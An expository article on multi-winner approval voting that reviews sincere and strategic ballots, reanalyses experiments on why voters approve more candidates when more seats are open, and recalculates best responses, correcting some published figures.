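# How the number of seats changes the way people vote in approval elections

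## Approval voting for one seat and for several

In approval voting, each voter ticks as many names on the ballot as they like, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Brams and Fishburn worked out much of the early theory in *Approval Voting* (1978), with single offices in mind. One of their examples was the 1970 race for a New York seat in the US Senate, which a conservative won with 39 percent of the vote while two more liberal opponents split 61 percent. Under approval voting, some of the liberal voters would probably have ticked both. Professional societies have since adopted the method for their own elections, and it extends easily to boards and committees, where several seats are open at once.

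In experiments on approval voting, people tick more names when more seats are open. This needs explaining, because the candidates are the same and voters like each of them exactly as much as before. The rules don't require extra names either. Weber, in an essay also called *Approval Voting*, points out that in an ordinary election for a three-seat commission, the voting machine can stop each voter at three names. Approval voting raises that limit to the length of the whole list, so a voter may tick five names for one seat, or one name for three.

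### Counting the ballots

In an approval election, m candidates compete for k seats. A ballot is any subset of the candidates, so there are 2^m possible ballots, or 16 with four candidates. A candidate's score is the number of ballots that include them, and the k candidates with the highest scores win the seats.

Say five people vote on candidates A, B, C and D. The first ticks A and B, the second only B, the third A, B and C, the fourth B and D, and the fifth A, C and D. That gives B four approvals, A three, and C and D two each. If there is one seat, B wins it. If there are three, B and A win the first two, and C and D tie for the third.

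To break that tie, theorists usually fix an order of the candidates in advance, and C wins if the order is alphabetical. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, drew lots instead in their experiment, which would give C and D an even chance. The method matters because a single ballot changes the result only where two candidates are tied or one vote apart, and Janeczko and Faliszewski found in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* that ties are quite frequent in elections of moderate size.

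### What a committee is worth to a voter

When there is one seat, a voter who knows what they think of each candidate also knows what they think of each possible winner. With three seats the results are committees, and the theory needs some way to get from opinions about people to opinions about groups. Scheuerman and colleagues simply add. If u(c) is the value of candidate c to the voter, then a committee W is worth

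u(W) = Σ u(c), summed over every c in W.

When a lottery decides who gets a seat, the expected value to a voter is the sum of each candidate's value multiplied by their chance of a seat. Scheuerman and colleagues give the example of a voter who values A at 0.40, B at 0, C at 0.20 and D at 0.01. To this voter, the committee of A, B and C is worth 0.60 and the committee of A, B and D is worth 0.41, so drawing lots between C and D for the last seat is worth the average, 0.505.

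Not every voter has additive values. If a voter wants one engineer on the board and has no use for a second, the second engineer's value depends on who else is elected. But assuming additive values rules out one explanation for why a voter's ballot might change with the number of seats. Under this assumption, A is worth 0.40 to the voter whether there is one seat or three, so a change in the ballot cannot be due to the candidates becoming worth more.

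### Complete, sincere and strategic ballots

On a complete ballot, the voter approves every candidate who has a positive value to them. The voter in the example has only one complete ballot, for A, C and D, though D's place on it depends on where the voter sets zero. On a sincere ballot, a voter who approves a candidate also approves everyone they like better. The voter in the example ranks the candidates A, C, D, B, so they have several sincere ballots: A alone; A and C; A, C and D; and all four candidates. A ballot for A and D is insincere because it skips C.

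Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, also count the empty ballot as sincere. A voter who is never indifferent between two candidates then has m + 1 sincere ballots, five in this case. The empty ballot and the full ballot each add the same amount to every candidate's score, so neither affects the result. That leaves m − 1 ballots to consider, three in this case.

A voter votes strategically when they choose a ballot for its effect on who wins. Their best response is the ballot with the highest expected value, given how they expect the others to vote. Suppose the voter in the example votes sixth in the election above, when the other five ballots are already known. There are three seats to fill, and a lottery breaks ties.

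| Ballot | Sincere | Complete | Winners | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | A, B, and C or D by lot | 0.505 |
| A, C | yes | no | A, B, C | 0.60 |
| A, C, D | yes | yes | A, B, and C or D by lot | 0.505 |
| A, B, C, D | yes | no | A, B, and C or D by lot | 0.505 |
| C | no | no | A, B, C | 0.60 |
| A, D | no | no | A, B, D | 0.41 |

The voter's expected utility cannot exceed 0.60, because no ballot can get B elected. Approving A and C achieves 0.60, so that ballot is a best response, and it is also sincere and incomplete. Adding D would lower the voter's expected utility by 0.095, because D would then tie with C and a lottery would again decide C's seat. If ties were broken alphabetically, adding D would not lower it.

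The ballot for C alone does equally well, because A already has enough approvals to be safe. It is insincere because it leaves out A, whom the voter prefers to C, but the voter can add A and lose nothing. *How long is a piece of string* (2017) uses the same repair to prove that a voter in an election with several seats always has a sincere best response. The proof starts from a best response with no superfluous names and adds every candidate the voter prefers to somebody already on it. The expanded ballot is still a best response. With m candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots therefore has to check only m + 1 ballots instead of 2^m, or 11 instead of 1,024 when there are ten candidates.

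An observer still cannot tell from a ballot alone whether the voter was being strategic. A voter who always ticks their two favourites, without looking at the tally, will also hand in A and C. In *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) nevertheless label every incomplete ballot strategic, reasoning that the voter has left some information out. That label also covers anyone who ticks two names out of habit, so it blurs the difference between habit and strategy, which matters for explaining why people tick more names when there are more seats.

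### Voters with two classes of candidates, and voters with more

Suppose a voter sorts the candidates into good and bad, valuing every good candidate at 1 and every bad one at 0. Approving a good candidate may keep out a bad one, which is a gain, or another good one, which makes no difference. Approving a bad candidate can only do harm or have no effect. This voter should therefore approve all the good candidates and only those, whatever the tally and however many seats there are.

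For one seat, Brams and Fishburn proved this and its converse. They call a ballot admissible if no other ballot does at least as well in every situation and better in some. A voter who is not indifferent among all the candidates has a single admissible ballot if and only if their preferences split the candidates into exactly two classes. (Strictly, a two-class voter who ticks only some of the good candidates is also sincere, because they like nobody better than the ones they ticked. But that ballot is not admissible.)

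A voter with finer preferences again has to choose how to vote. For the voter in the example, approving D gains 0.01 if D displaces B and loses 0.19 if D displaces C. Which is more likely depends on how the others vote, so the voter cannot decide by thinking about D alone. If the voter casts only sincere ballots, the only decision is what Weber describes as "where to draw the line."

An approval ballot also doesn't show which of the unapproved candidates the voter prefers. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, a 2020 survey of the field, observes that the meaning of an approval is fairly clear, since the voter would like to see that candidate on the committee, but that the meaning of a missing approval is much less clear. For example, a ballot for A and C doesn't show that the voter prefers D to B.

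How many real voters sort candidates into only two classes is an empirical question. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, thought the assumption that they do was "contrived and empirically unlikely" and complained that the method's best-known virtues depend on it. The assumption also does little to explain why people vote differently when the number of seats changes, since a self-interested voter with two classes would tick the same names for one seat as for three.

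### The dispute over the word "sincere"

Under the no-gaps definition, a sincere voter who votes for some candidate also votes for everyone they prefer to that candidate. The definition was already in Brams and Fishburn's article, but later authors usually quote it from Brams (1982), in *Strategic information and voting behavior*. Niemi objected that it has nothing to do with approval. A voter who likes one candidate and detests the other three can vote for the favourite and the two least bad of the others, and still count as sincere. Several different ballots can also count as sincere for the same voter, who then has to choose among them on some other ground. Niemi wrote that this "almost begs voters to behave strategically."

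Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* (2007), kept the definition but accepted part of the complaint, namely that the definition gives no clear instruction even to a voter who wants to be honest. Endriss also found support for the definition in elections for one seat where ties are broken by an even lottery. There, a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants the highest expected value never does better with an insincere ballot than with the best sincere one. Endriss added that voters can still choose strategically among sincere ballots and often gain by it, so the result does not really answer Niemi, who was worried about that choice.

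The result also depends on the voter knowing the other ballots. Brams and Fishburn had described a case where a voter without that knowledge has good reason to leave a gap. In their case, there is one seat, and every other voter approves either A and C or D and B. The voter thinks each camp is equally likely to be larger and expects a margin of more than one vote. A ballot for A and D then breaks the tie within the larger camp, electing A in one case and D in the other. With the values used above, that ballot has an expected value of 0.205, while the best sincere ballot, A alone, is worth 0.2025. The difference is tiny with these numbers, but it would grow if D were worth more.

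Other authors define "sincere" differently. Weber calls voters sincere when they know nothing of the others' intentions and approve every candidate who is above average for them. *Sincere Voting with Cardinal Preferences* (2007) derives the same ballot from what a voter would do as the conditions for voting strategically vanish. The four values in the example average 0.1525, so by this definition the voter's only sincere ballot is A and C, and the complete ballot is not sincere. Endriss (2013), in *Sincerity and manipulation under approval voting*, argues that "truthful", which some papers use for the complete ballot, has no proper meaning here. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 different orders and there are only 16 ballots, so a voter cannot report their full ranking. Computational work on voting has mostly kept the no-gaps definition, which is the most useful one for counting ticks because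 a sincere voter then chooses only one number, how far down the list to go.

### Three explanations for the extra ticks

Neither the complete ballot nor a fixed habit of ticking two favourites depends on the number of seats. A voter who ticks more candidates when there are more seats must therefore be responding to the number of seats, and there are three accounts of how. The first is that extra approvals benefit voters more when there are more seats, and voters act on this. The second is that voters take the number of seats as a guide to how many names to tick, so three seats suggest three names. The third is that more candidates look electable when more seats are open, and voters tick the candidates they like who seem to have a chance.

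## How approvals changed with the number of seats in experiments

Nearly all the evidence that people approve more candidates when more seats are open comes from two experiments by one team, Jaelle Scheuerman, Jason Harman, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable. In one, students cast hypothetical votes, and in the other, online workers earned money when certain candidates won. Participants in both saw a sum of money beside each candidate and a tally of the votes so far.

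### Students casting hypothetical votes

In *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019) asked 129 undergraduates at two universities to vote in four elections with five candidates each. Every election had two seats for 66 of the students and three seats for the other 63. Each student voted last, and alphabetical order settled ties. The students earned nothing from the results and were told only that the sum assigned to each candidate represented how much they preferred that candidate.

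In all four elections, A was worth 5 cents, B 10 cents and E 25 cents. The elections differed in the value of C and D and in the tally.

| Election | Value of C, D | Votes so far for A, B, C, D, E | Most common ballot, two seats | Most common ballot, three seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless leader | 0, 0 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | E (24%) | B, E (24%) |
| One-cent leader | 1¢, 0 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | E (26%) | B, E (22%) |
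| Two leaders far ahead | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 | none stood out | E (30%) |
| Disliked leader | 0, −$1 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 | E (27%) | A, B, E (27%) |

Students with three seats to fill ticked 2.17 names on average, about 0.4 more than the 1.75 ticked by students with two. The difference also appeared within single elections. In the one with the one-cent leader, 12 of the 63 students with three seats ticked exactly A, B and E, the three candidates worth more than a cent, compared with only 2 of the 66 students with two seats.

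Scheuerman and colleagues don't report the spread of the answers or a test of the difference in means, but the difference is probably not due to chance. Suppose the number of ticks had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is on the high side for ballots that mostly hold one to three names. Suppose also that each student ticked the same number of names all four times, so that the four ballots carry no more information than one. The difference would still be about two standard errors. It could, however, reflect a difference between the groups of students, because the paper doesn't say that they were assigned at random.

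Complete ballots rose from 9.09% with two seats to 15.87% with three, or from 24 ballots to 40. This rise comes almost entirely from the election with the disliked leader. There, 17 students with three seats cast the complete ballot, against at most 4 with two seats. In the other three elections together, the complete share was 12% with three seats and between 10% and 12% with two. For three seats the complete ballot was also a best response to the disliked leader, so those 17 students may have been working out how to keep D off the committee. (The payoffs in the paper for this election don't fit alphabetical tie-breaking, but the complete ballot comes out best for three seats either way.)

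More students followed a rule of thumb that Scheuerman and colleagues call "take the X best", which means approving their X favourite candidates and ignoring the tally. The researchers count a ballot under this rule only if it leaves out at least one candidate of positive value. The rule fit 37% of two-seat ballots and 38% of three-seat ballots. These shares combine every value of X, so they can stay the same even if voters switch from approving one favourite to approving two.

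Individual students were fairly consistent. Nine approved the X best in all four elections, and twelve more did so in three of the four. Five cast a best response whenever one existed. But in the election with two leaders far ahead, 13 students approved only the leaders, although neither was worth anything to them. These ballots are hard to interpret because nothing was at stake.

### The paid experiment

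For the second experiment, Scheuerman and colleagues recruited 104 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each person got $1 for taking part and a bonus of up to $8, depending on who won the elections. Paying people a set sum for each candidate elected creates what economists call induced preferences, so the experimenters know what each candidate is worth in money to the voter and don't have to guess it from the ballot. The researchers circulated the first results in 2019 and published the main analysis in 2021.

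All participants began with elections for one seat. Scheuerman and colleagues then randomly assigned 50 participants to two-seat elections and 54 to three-seat elections for the rest of the session. They also increased the number of missing ballots, meaning votes still to be cast after the participant's own, from zero to one and then to three. A lottery broke ties. After each vote, participants saw who had won, how much they had earned and how the missing voters had voted.

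There were six sets of candidates. The table gives what a participant earned if a candidate won a seat and, in brackets, the votes that candidate already had.

| Scenario | Seats | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 1, 2, 3 | 5¢ (3) | 10¢ (3) | 1¢ (3) | 0 (4) | 25¢ (3) |
| Scenario B | 1, 2, 3 | 5¢ (3) | 10¢ (3) | 1¢ (4) | 25¢ (3) | 0 (3) |
| Dominated | 1, 2 | 5¢ (1) | 10¢ (1) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) | 25¢ (1) |
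| Dominated | 3 | 10¢ (1) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) | 25¢ (1) |
| Disliked candidate | 1, 2, 3 | 5¢ (3) | 10¢ (3) | 0 (4) | −$1 (4) | 25¢ (4) |
| Neutral leader | 1, 2, 3 | 10¢ (3) | 0 (4) | 15¢ (3) | 20¢ (3) | 0 (3) |

The charts in *Heuristics and Biases in Approval Voting*, a dissertation chapter on the same experiment, show missing ballots in the neutral-leader scenario only when there was one seat. Each person therefore voted in 15 elections for one seat and then in 13 for two or three seats.

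This order makes any comparison with one seat hard to interpret. People had cast 15 ballots and seen 15 results before their first election with several seats. If they then ticked more names, the cause might be the extra seats or what they had learned. Learning could have led them to tick more names or fewer. In Scenario A with one seat, a person who ticked both B and E might see B win the lottery for 10 cents when E would have paid 25, and tick fewer names next time. A person who ticked only E and saw E lose might tick more. Starting half the participants with several seats would have separated the two causes.

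The comparison between two seats and three does not have this problem, because both groups had voted in the same 15 elections and were then assigned at random. A smaller weakness is that, after the split, people with three seats saw more winners and usually larger payouts, so their later ballots reflect that experience as well as the number of seats. People may also have been tired by then. Tired voters are more likely to use an easy rule, such as approving as many candidates as there are seats, so the experiment could overstate how common such rules are among fresh voters.

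### Scenarios A and B

In Scenarios A and B, four candidates had a positive value, but one of them was worth only one cent. Scheuerman and colleagues wanted to see whether people would bother to approve that candidate, who was tied with the others in Scenario A and led in Scenario B. For each number of seats, each person voted six times, once in each scenario at each level of missing ballots. The shares below are shares of ballots, not of people.

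| | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 50 | 54 |
| Ballots | 624 | 300 | 324 |
| Two or three names | 57.9% | 70.7% | not reported |
| Exactly three names | not reported | at most 40% | 61.7% |
| Exactly the voter's k favourites | 22.8% | 30.7% | 58.3% |
| Complete ballot (four names) | 15.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues combine ballots with two and three names in their results for one and two seats, but report ballots with three names separately for three seats, so their headline figures are hard to compare. With two seats, 70.7% of ballots had two or three names and 30.7% had exactly the voter's two favourites, so at most 40% had three names. With three seats, 61.7% did. This gap of at least 21.7 percentage points is between randomly assigned groups, so it is the best evidence from these two scenarios that the number of seats matters.

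With one seat, ballots with two or three names together made up only 57.9% of the total, so three-name ballots were certainly less common than with three seats. But the elections were always held in the same order, which weakens this comparison.

With three seats, people ticked exactly three names more often, and the share of complete ballots, with all four valuable candidates ticked, fell from 13.7% to 9.0%. That is a difference of only about a dozen ballots, so it may be chance. Still, there is no sign that an extra seat made people more willing to tick a candidate worth one cent.

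Most people approved their X best candidates, for some number X. Scheuerman and colleagues put the share at 78.8% in Scenario A and 77.8% in Scenario B, though their earlier paper has these two figures the other way round. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues report in *Modeling Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, a poster on the same data, that 90.9% voted sincerely, in the no-gaps sense. People were much worse at choosing the right X, and only about a fifth of the ballots in each scenario were best responses.

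### Six ballots from each person

Scheuerman and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which compare how often each kind of ballot occurred under two conditions with how often it would have occurred if people had voted alike in both. They found that ballots for three seats differed from ballots for one seat and from ballots for two (P < 0.005). They report no difference between one seat and two, or between Scenario A and Scenario B. The dissertation chapter gives P < 0.005 in the text but P < 0.0005 in the chart captions.

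These P values are too small, because an ordinary chi-squared test is valid only if the ballots are independent. The 324 ballots for three seats came from 54 people who voted six times each, and people tend to vote in similar ways each time. When there were several seats, Scheuerman and colleagues' best model could predict a person's sixth ballot from the other five about two times in three. If any two ballots from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 324 ballots would carry as much information as about 93 independent ones.

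Even under a stricter calculation, the difference between two seats and three is unlikely to be due to chance. In the worst case, each person ticked three names either on all six ballots or on none, so the experiment had only 50 independent observations for two seats and 54 for three. The difference between 40% and 61.7% would then be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in forty. That is much weaker evidence than P < 0.005 suggests, but the calculation ignores any information in the repeated ballots and uses the highest possible share for two seats.

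Ignoring that the same people appear in both conditions can make a test miss a real effect. The test for missing ballots did ignore this, so it was much less able to detect small changes. Scheuerman and colleagues found no significant effect of missing ballots in either scenario. The two-seat result is still informative, because one missing ballot was enough to change the best response from approving one candidate to approving two, and people's votes did not noticeably change to match. But the test could have missed a modest effect, and practice could also have hidden one, because the number of missing ballots always rose in the same order.

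The lack of a detected difference between one seat and two is weak evidence of no effect, for the same reasons. All 50 people who voted with two seats to fill had already voted with one. The share of ballots with two or three names did rise, from 57.9% with one seat to 70.7% with two.

### The dominated scenarios

In the dominated scenarios, candidates worth nothing to the participant were so far ahead that the participant's vote could not elect a candidate they liked unless three ballots were missing. The complete ballot was still the most common choice, at 44.2% for one and two seats combined and 62.3% for three seats. Abstention came next, at 16.5% and 20.4% respectively.

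Here people did respond to missing ballots in the elections for one and two seats, where 22.7% abstained when no ballots were missing and 2.6% when three were. People seem to have noticed that three missing ballots created a small chance of electing somebody worth money. With three seats, abstention fell from 25.9% to 14.8%, but the change was not significant.

Scheuerman and colleagues also found that people used different strategies for one seat and for two (P < 0.0005), although the candidates and the tally were identical. The one-seat elections again came first. The comparison between two and three seats, which is the randomised one elsewhere, can't isolate the effect of the number of seats here because the candidates changed too. The two-seat elections had three candidates of positive value, while the three-seat elections had only two, so a person who always cast the complete ballot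 would tick fewer names for three seats than for two.

### The disliked candidate

In this scenario a participant lost a dollar if D won a seat, four times as much as they could gain from E. Scheuerman and colleagues expected some people to try to keep D out by voting for every other candidate, even C, who was worth nothing to them. They call this regret minimisation, and it was a best response in most versions of the scenario.

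Voters tended to approve as many names as there were seats. The most common number of names was one with one seat (37.9% of ballots), two with two seats (40.0%), and three with three seats (53.7%). With three seats, a best response needed four names. Voters seem to have followed a rule of thumb, but three names was also the complete ballot, so people who simply approved everyone they liked would have produced the same peak at three.

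The number of missing ballots made some difference when there was one seat. The share voting for everyone except D was 5.8% with no missing ballots, 4.8% with one and 17.3% with three, while ballots for E alone fell from 46.1% to 23.1%. In a short conference version, Scheuerman and colleagues attribute the rise from 5.8% to 17.3% to the elections for three seats. This must be a mistake, because the percentages correspond to 6 and 18 people out of 104, and no whole number of people out of 54 gives either figure.

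### The neutral leader

The neutral-leader scenario had three candidates worth 10, 15 and 20 cents, and a candidate worth nothing who led the rest by one vote. When no ballots were missing, 44.2% of people (46 of 104) cast the complete ballot for one seat, 56% (28 of 50) for two seats and 81.5% (44 of 54) for three. With three seats, approving only C and D would have paid slightly more than the complete ballot.

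This is the cleanest result in either experiment because people were randomly assigned to two or three seats, saw the same candidates and tally, and each cast one ballot, which avoids the problem of repeated answers. A simple test comparing the counts for two and three seats gives P < 0.01. Scheuerman and colleagues also report a significant change across the number of seats (P < 0.005).

Yet in the same paper's discussion, they write that the dominated and neutral-leader scenarios showed "no relation" between the number of names ticked and the number of seats. For the neutral leader, this contradicts their figures. The complete ballot had three names, so a rise in complete ballots from 56% to 81.5% is also a rise in ballots with three names. Perhaps they meant that the complete ballot was the most common at every number of seats, which is true, but the share of people who cast it still depended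 on the number of seats.

Missing ballots had no significant effect here, though the complete share tended to rise as more ballots were missing. With one seat, it was 44.2% with none missing, 47.1% with one and 57.7% with three.

### Averages over all the scenarios

The average number of names approved across all the paid elections did not rise with each extra seat. In another poster, *Heuristics and Voting Behavior in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues report averages of 2.26 names for one seat, 2.61 for two and 2.58 for three. The only clear rise was between one seat and two, and the order of the elections could explain it. There was no clear rise between the randomised groups.

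Part of the reason is the change of candidates in the dominated scenario, which accounts for 3 of the 13 elections with several seats. About 62% of the ballots there were complete, and with three seats a complete ballot had only two names. If those voters had been given a third candidate worth ticking, as the voters with two seats were, the average for three seats would have been about 0.14 higher, at 2.72, only slightly above 2.61. This assumes that all of them would have ticked the third name.

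Some changes also cancel out in the averages. In Scenarios A and B, for example, people filling three seats cast more ballots with three names but fewer with four. Over all scenarios, the share of complete ballots was 33.6% for both one and two seats and 46.1% for three, although it fell in Scenarios A and B. A complete ballot had four names in those two scenarios and two or three in the others, so the share of complete ballots is a poor measure of how many names people tick.

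The paid experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Scheuerman and colleagues' 2021 statement that voters tend to approve more candidates as more seats open. Going from two seats to three made people more likely to tick exactly three names when at least three candidates were worth ticking. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about going from one seat to two, and none about four seats or more.

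### Replications and related work

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with human voters as of December 2026. Fishburn (1988) describes an earlier field experiment that produced data on how voters spread their approvals. It included two contests with three candidates for one office and one with five candidates for two positions. But the contests differed in their candidates as well as in the number of seats, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an extra seat.

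Researchers who simulate elections often change the number of seats without changing the ballots. In *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (2025), the number of seats ranges from 3 to 11. Simulated voters either approve each candidate with a fixed probability of 0.3 or 0.5, or approve everyone within a fixed distance of their own position. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) also bases approvals on distance. Its simulated committees have a half, a quarter or an eighth as many members as there are candidates, but committee size does not affect the approvals. Keeping the ballots the same is a reasonable simplification for comparing voting rules. But if real voters behave like the people in the paid experiment, researchers cannot reliably use ballots collected for a small committee to predict how the same people would vote for a larger one.

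## Extra seats can make extra approvals pay: small elections with a known tally

The first explanation for the extra approvals is that they earn the voter more. Scenario B of the paid experiment is small enough to check this by hand. Candidate D was worth 25 cents to the participant, B 10, A 5, C 1 and E nothing. C had four votes and each of the others had three. With no missing ballots, the tie-breaking lottery was the only source of chance.

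### Scenario B by hand

With one seat, if the participant approves only D, D ties with C on four votes, and the ballot is worth (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13 dollars. Adding B makes it a three-way tie worth 0.36/3 = 0.12 dollars. B is a decent candidate, but approving B cuts D's chance of winning from a half to a third. Also adding A makes it a four-way tie worth 0.41/4 = 0.1025 dollars.

With two seats, approving only D leaves C and D with four votes each. Both win seats without a lottery, so the ballot is worth 0.26. If the participant adds B, three candidates draw lots for two seats and each has a two-thirds chance, so the ballot is worth 2/3 × 0.36 = 0.24. D, who was certain of a seat, now misses out one time in three. If the participant also adds A, four candidates draw lots for two seats, and the ballot is worth 1/2 × 0.41 = 0.205.

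With three seats, approving only D again elects C and D, and A, B and E draw lots for the third seat. That draw is worth 0.05 on average, for a total of 0.31. Approving B as well gives B four votes, level with C and D, so those three fill the seats and the ballot is worth 0.36 for certain. B takes the seat that would otherwise be filled by lot, and D's seat stays safe. Approving A too creates a four-way tie for three seats, worth 3/4 × 0.41 = 0.3075 on average.

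| Ballot | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | **0.13** | **0.26** | 0.31 |
| D, B | 0.12 | 0.24 | **0.36** |
| D, B, A | 0.1025 | 0.205 | 0.3075 |
| D, B, A, C (complete) | 0.01 | 0.143 | 0.277 |

The best response is therefore to approve one candidate when there are one or two seats, and two candidates when there are three. The complete ballot is the worst of the four ballots in all three cases, because it gives C a fifth vote, which guarantees C a seat.

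### When an extra name pays

Scenarios A and B and the neutral-leader scenario have similar tallies, with one candidate a vote ahead and the others level. If the voter approves X of the others, X + 1 candidates tie at the top. As long as they are enough to fill the seats, each of them gets a seat with probability k/(X + 1), so the ballot is worth

k × (the average value of the tied candidates).

Adding a candidate raises the average only if that candidate is worth more than the current average. In Scenario B, candidates C and D average 0.13 and candidate B is worth 0.10, so adding B lowers the average. The number of seats doesn't affect this comparison.

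The number of seats matters only when the tied candidates are too few to fill them. An extra name then displaces nobody, so the voter should keep adding favourites until the seats are full. With k seats, that takes k − 1 names, because the leader has the other seat. The best number of names is therefore k − 1 or the number that gives the highest average, whichever is larger. In Scenarios A and B, this is one name for one or two seats and two names for three seats, and it would be three names for four seats.

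The result is different in the neutral-leader scenario, where the leader is worth nothing, D is worth 20 cents, C 15 and A 10. Approving only D gives an average of 10 cents. C is worth more than that, so adding C raises the average to 11.67 cents, but adding A as well would lower it to 11.25. The best response is to approve C and D whether there are one, two or three seats, so a strategic voter has no reason to approve more people as seats are added.

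Extra approvals matter most in the disliked-candidate scenario. The participant loses a dollar if D wins and gains 25 cents if E wins. C, D and E already have four votes each, while A and B have three. With one seat, approving E alone elects E. With two seats, the same ballot elects E but leaves C and D tied for the second seat, which is decided by lot, so the ballot's expected value is −25 cents. Approving C as well keeps D out and raises the value to 25 cents, even though C is worth nothing to the participant. That 50-cent gain is far more than anything at stake in Scenario B. With three seats, no ballot guarantees that D loses. The best response is to approve all four other candidates, so that A and B tie with D for the last seat and D's chance of winning falls to one in three. The shortest best response therefore grows from one approval to two and then to four as seats are added.

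### Missing ballots and errors in the published figures

Scheuerman and colleagues also calculated the best responses when other people had yet to vote. They assumed that each missing ballot was equally likely to be any of the 32 possible ones, which amounts to tossing a coin for each candidate. These are their results for Scenario B:

| Missing ballots | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
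| None | D (0.13) | D (0.26) | D, B (0.36) |
| One | D (0.12) | D, B (0.22) | D, B (0.31) |
| Three | D (0.11) | D, B (0.21) | D, B (0.29) |

Missing ballots change the best response only when there are two seats. Without missing ballots, approving D alone makes C and D certain winners. A missing ballot can bring A, B or E level with them, so approving B as well can help. With one missing ballot, approving both D and B is worth 0.2243, and approving D alone is worth 0.2233. Participants are unlikely to have noticed this difference of a tenth of a cent.

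Some of the other published optima do not follow from the published tallies. In Scenario A with two seats, approving E gives D and E four votes each, and they take both seats. No lottery is involved, so the value must be 0.25, but Scheuerman and colleagues give 0.22 in both the 2020 paper on heuristic strategies and the 2021 conference version of *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*. The table below lists the figures that need correcting for elections without missing ballots.

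| Scenario | Seats | Published best response | Recalculated best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2 | E (0.22) | E (0.25) |
| Scenario A | 3 | E, B (0.31) | E, B (0.35) |
| Neutral leader | 1 | complete ballot (0.11) | D, C (0.1167) |
| Neutral leader | 2 | complete ballot (0.23) | D, C (0.2333) |
| Neutral leader | 3 | D, C (0.32) | D, C (0.35) |

In Scenario A only the values are wrong, so the errors don't affect who counts as having found the best response. In the neutral-leader scenario, Scheuerman and colleagues name the wrong ballot as best for one seat and for two. They also name the complete ballot as best for one seat with one missing ballot, but a ballot for C and D is again slightly better (0.1148 against 0.1118).

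### Why k approvals are enough when ties follow a fixed order

If a voter knows the tally and a fixed order settles ties, the voter always has a best response that approves at most k candidates. To see why, take any ballot and let W be the committee it elects. Remove every approved candidate who is not in W. The winners keep their scores and no loser's score rises, so every winner still beats every loser, either on score or on the tie-breaking order. The new ballot therefore elects W again with at most k names. Adding any winners missing from the ballot raises only winners' scores, so a ballot for exactly the k winners also elects W and is just as good as the original.

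The argument fails when a lottery breaks ties, because the losers aren't known until the draw. In the disliked-candidate scenario with three seats, A and B both lose in some draws, but removing either from the ballot makes D more likely to win. The best three-name ballot is worth −0.175, compared with −0.033 for the best four-name ballot. The neutral leader case is another exception, with two names on the ballot for one seat.

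The tie-breaking rule also affects how quickly the best response grows. The table shows the shortest best response in Scenario B under four such rules.

| How ties are broken | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | D (0.13) | D (0.26) | D, B (0.36) |
| Alphabetically | B (0.10) | D (0.26) | D, B (0.36) |
| Against the voter | empty ballot (0.01) | D (0.26) | D, B (0.36) |
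| In the voter's favour | D (0.25) | D, B (0.35) | D, B, A (0.40) |

Under every rule, the shortest best response has more names for three seats than for one, which supports the first explanation. But when ties are broken in the voter's favor, a ballot for D, B and A is a best response for each of these numbers of seats, so a voter who doesn't mind ticking unnecessary names would have no reason to change that ballot when the number of seats changes.

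### How hard the best response is to find

Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, give a short method for voters who know the tally and expect ties to go against them. With k seats to fill, the voter finds the score of the candidate in place k. Candidates with higher scores have safe seats. The remaining seats go to candidates with exactly that score, so the voter approves their favourites among those, one for each remaining seat. Any approvals left over, up to k in all, can go to the safe candidates. Candidates with lower scores don't matter, since one more vote could at best bring them into a tie that they would lose.

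In Scenario B with three seats, the candidate in third place has three votes. Only C has more, so two seats remain, and the voter's favourites among the rest are D and B. The method gives a ballot for C, D and B, worth 0.36. Approving C is harmless because C already has a seat. (It does make the ballot insincere, since A is worth more to the voter than C.)

A computer can do this quickly even for a long list of candidates. But Meir and colleagues prove that the same problem is NP-complete under cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also give fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

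Lotteries take more work but are still manageable. In *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2013) study elections in which every ballot must name the same number of candidates. They group the candidates by how close each is to the last seat. Within each group the voter should always approve their favourites first, so a computer only has to try every combination of how many to approve from each group. Repeating this for every possible ballot length covers approval voting too.

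A problem that is easy for a computer can still be hard for a person. Participants in the paid experiment had 32 ballots to choose from, and comparing even three of them meant working out several lotteries, so Scheuerman and colleagues expected people to use simpler rules.

### Should the ballot have a limit?

Limiting voters to k approvals in an election for k seats seems harmless if they never need to approve more than k candidates. In Zurich's regional government elections, voters fill seven seats and may approve at most seven candidates. Barton Lee's *How long is a piece of string* examines whether theory supports such limits, assuming that voters know each other's ballots and that ties are broken in a fixed order.

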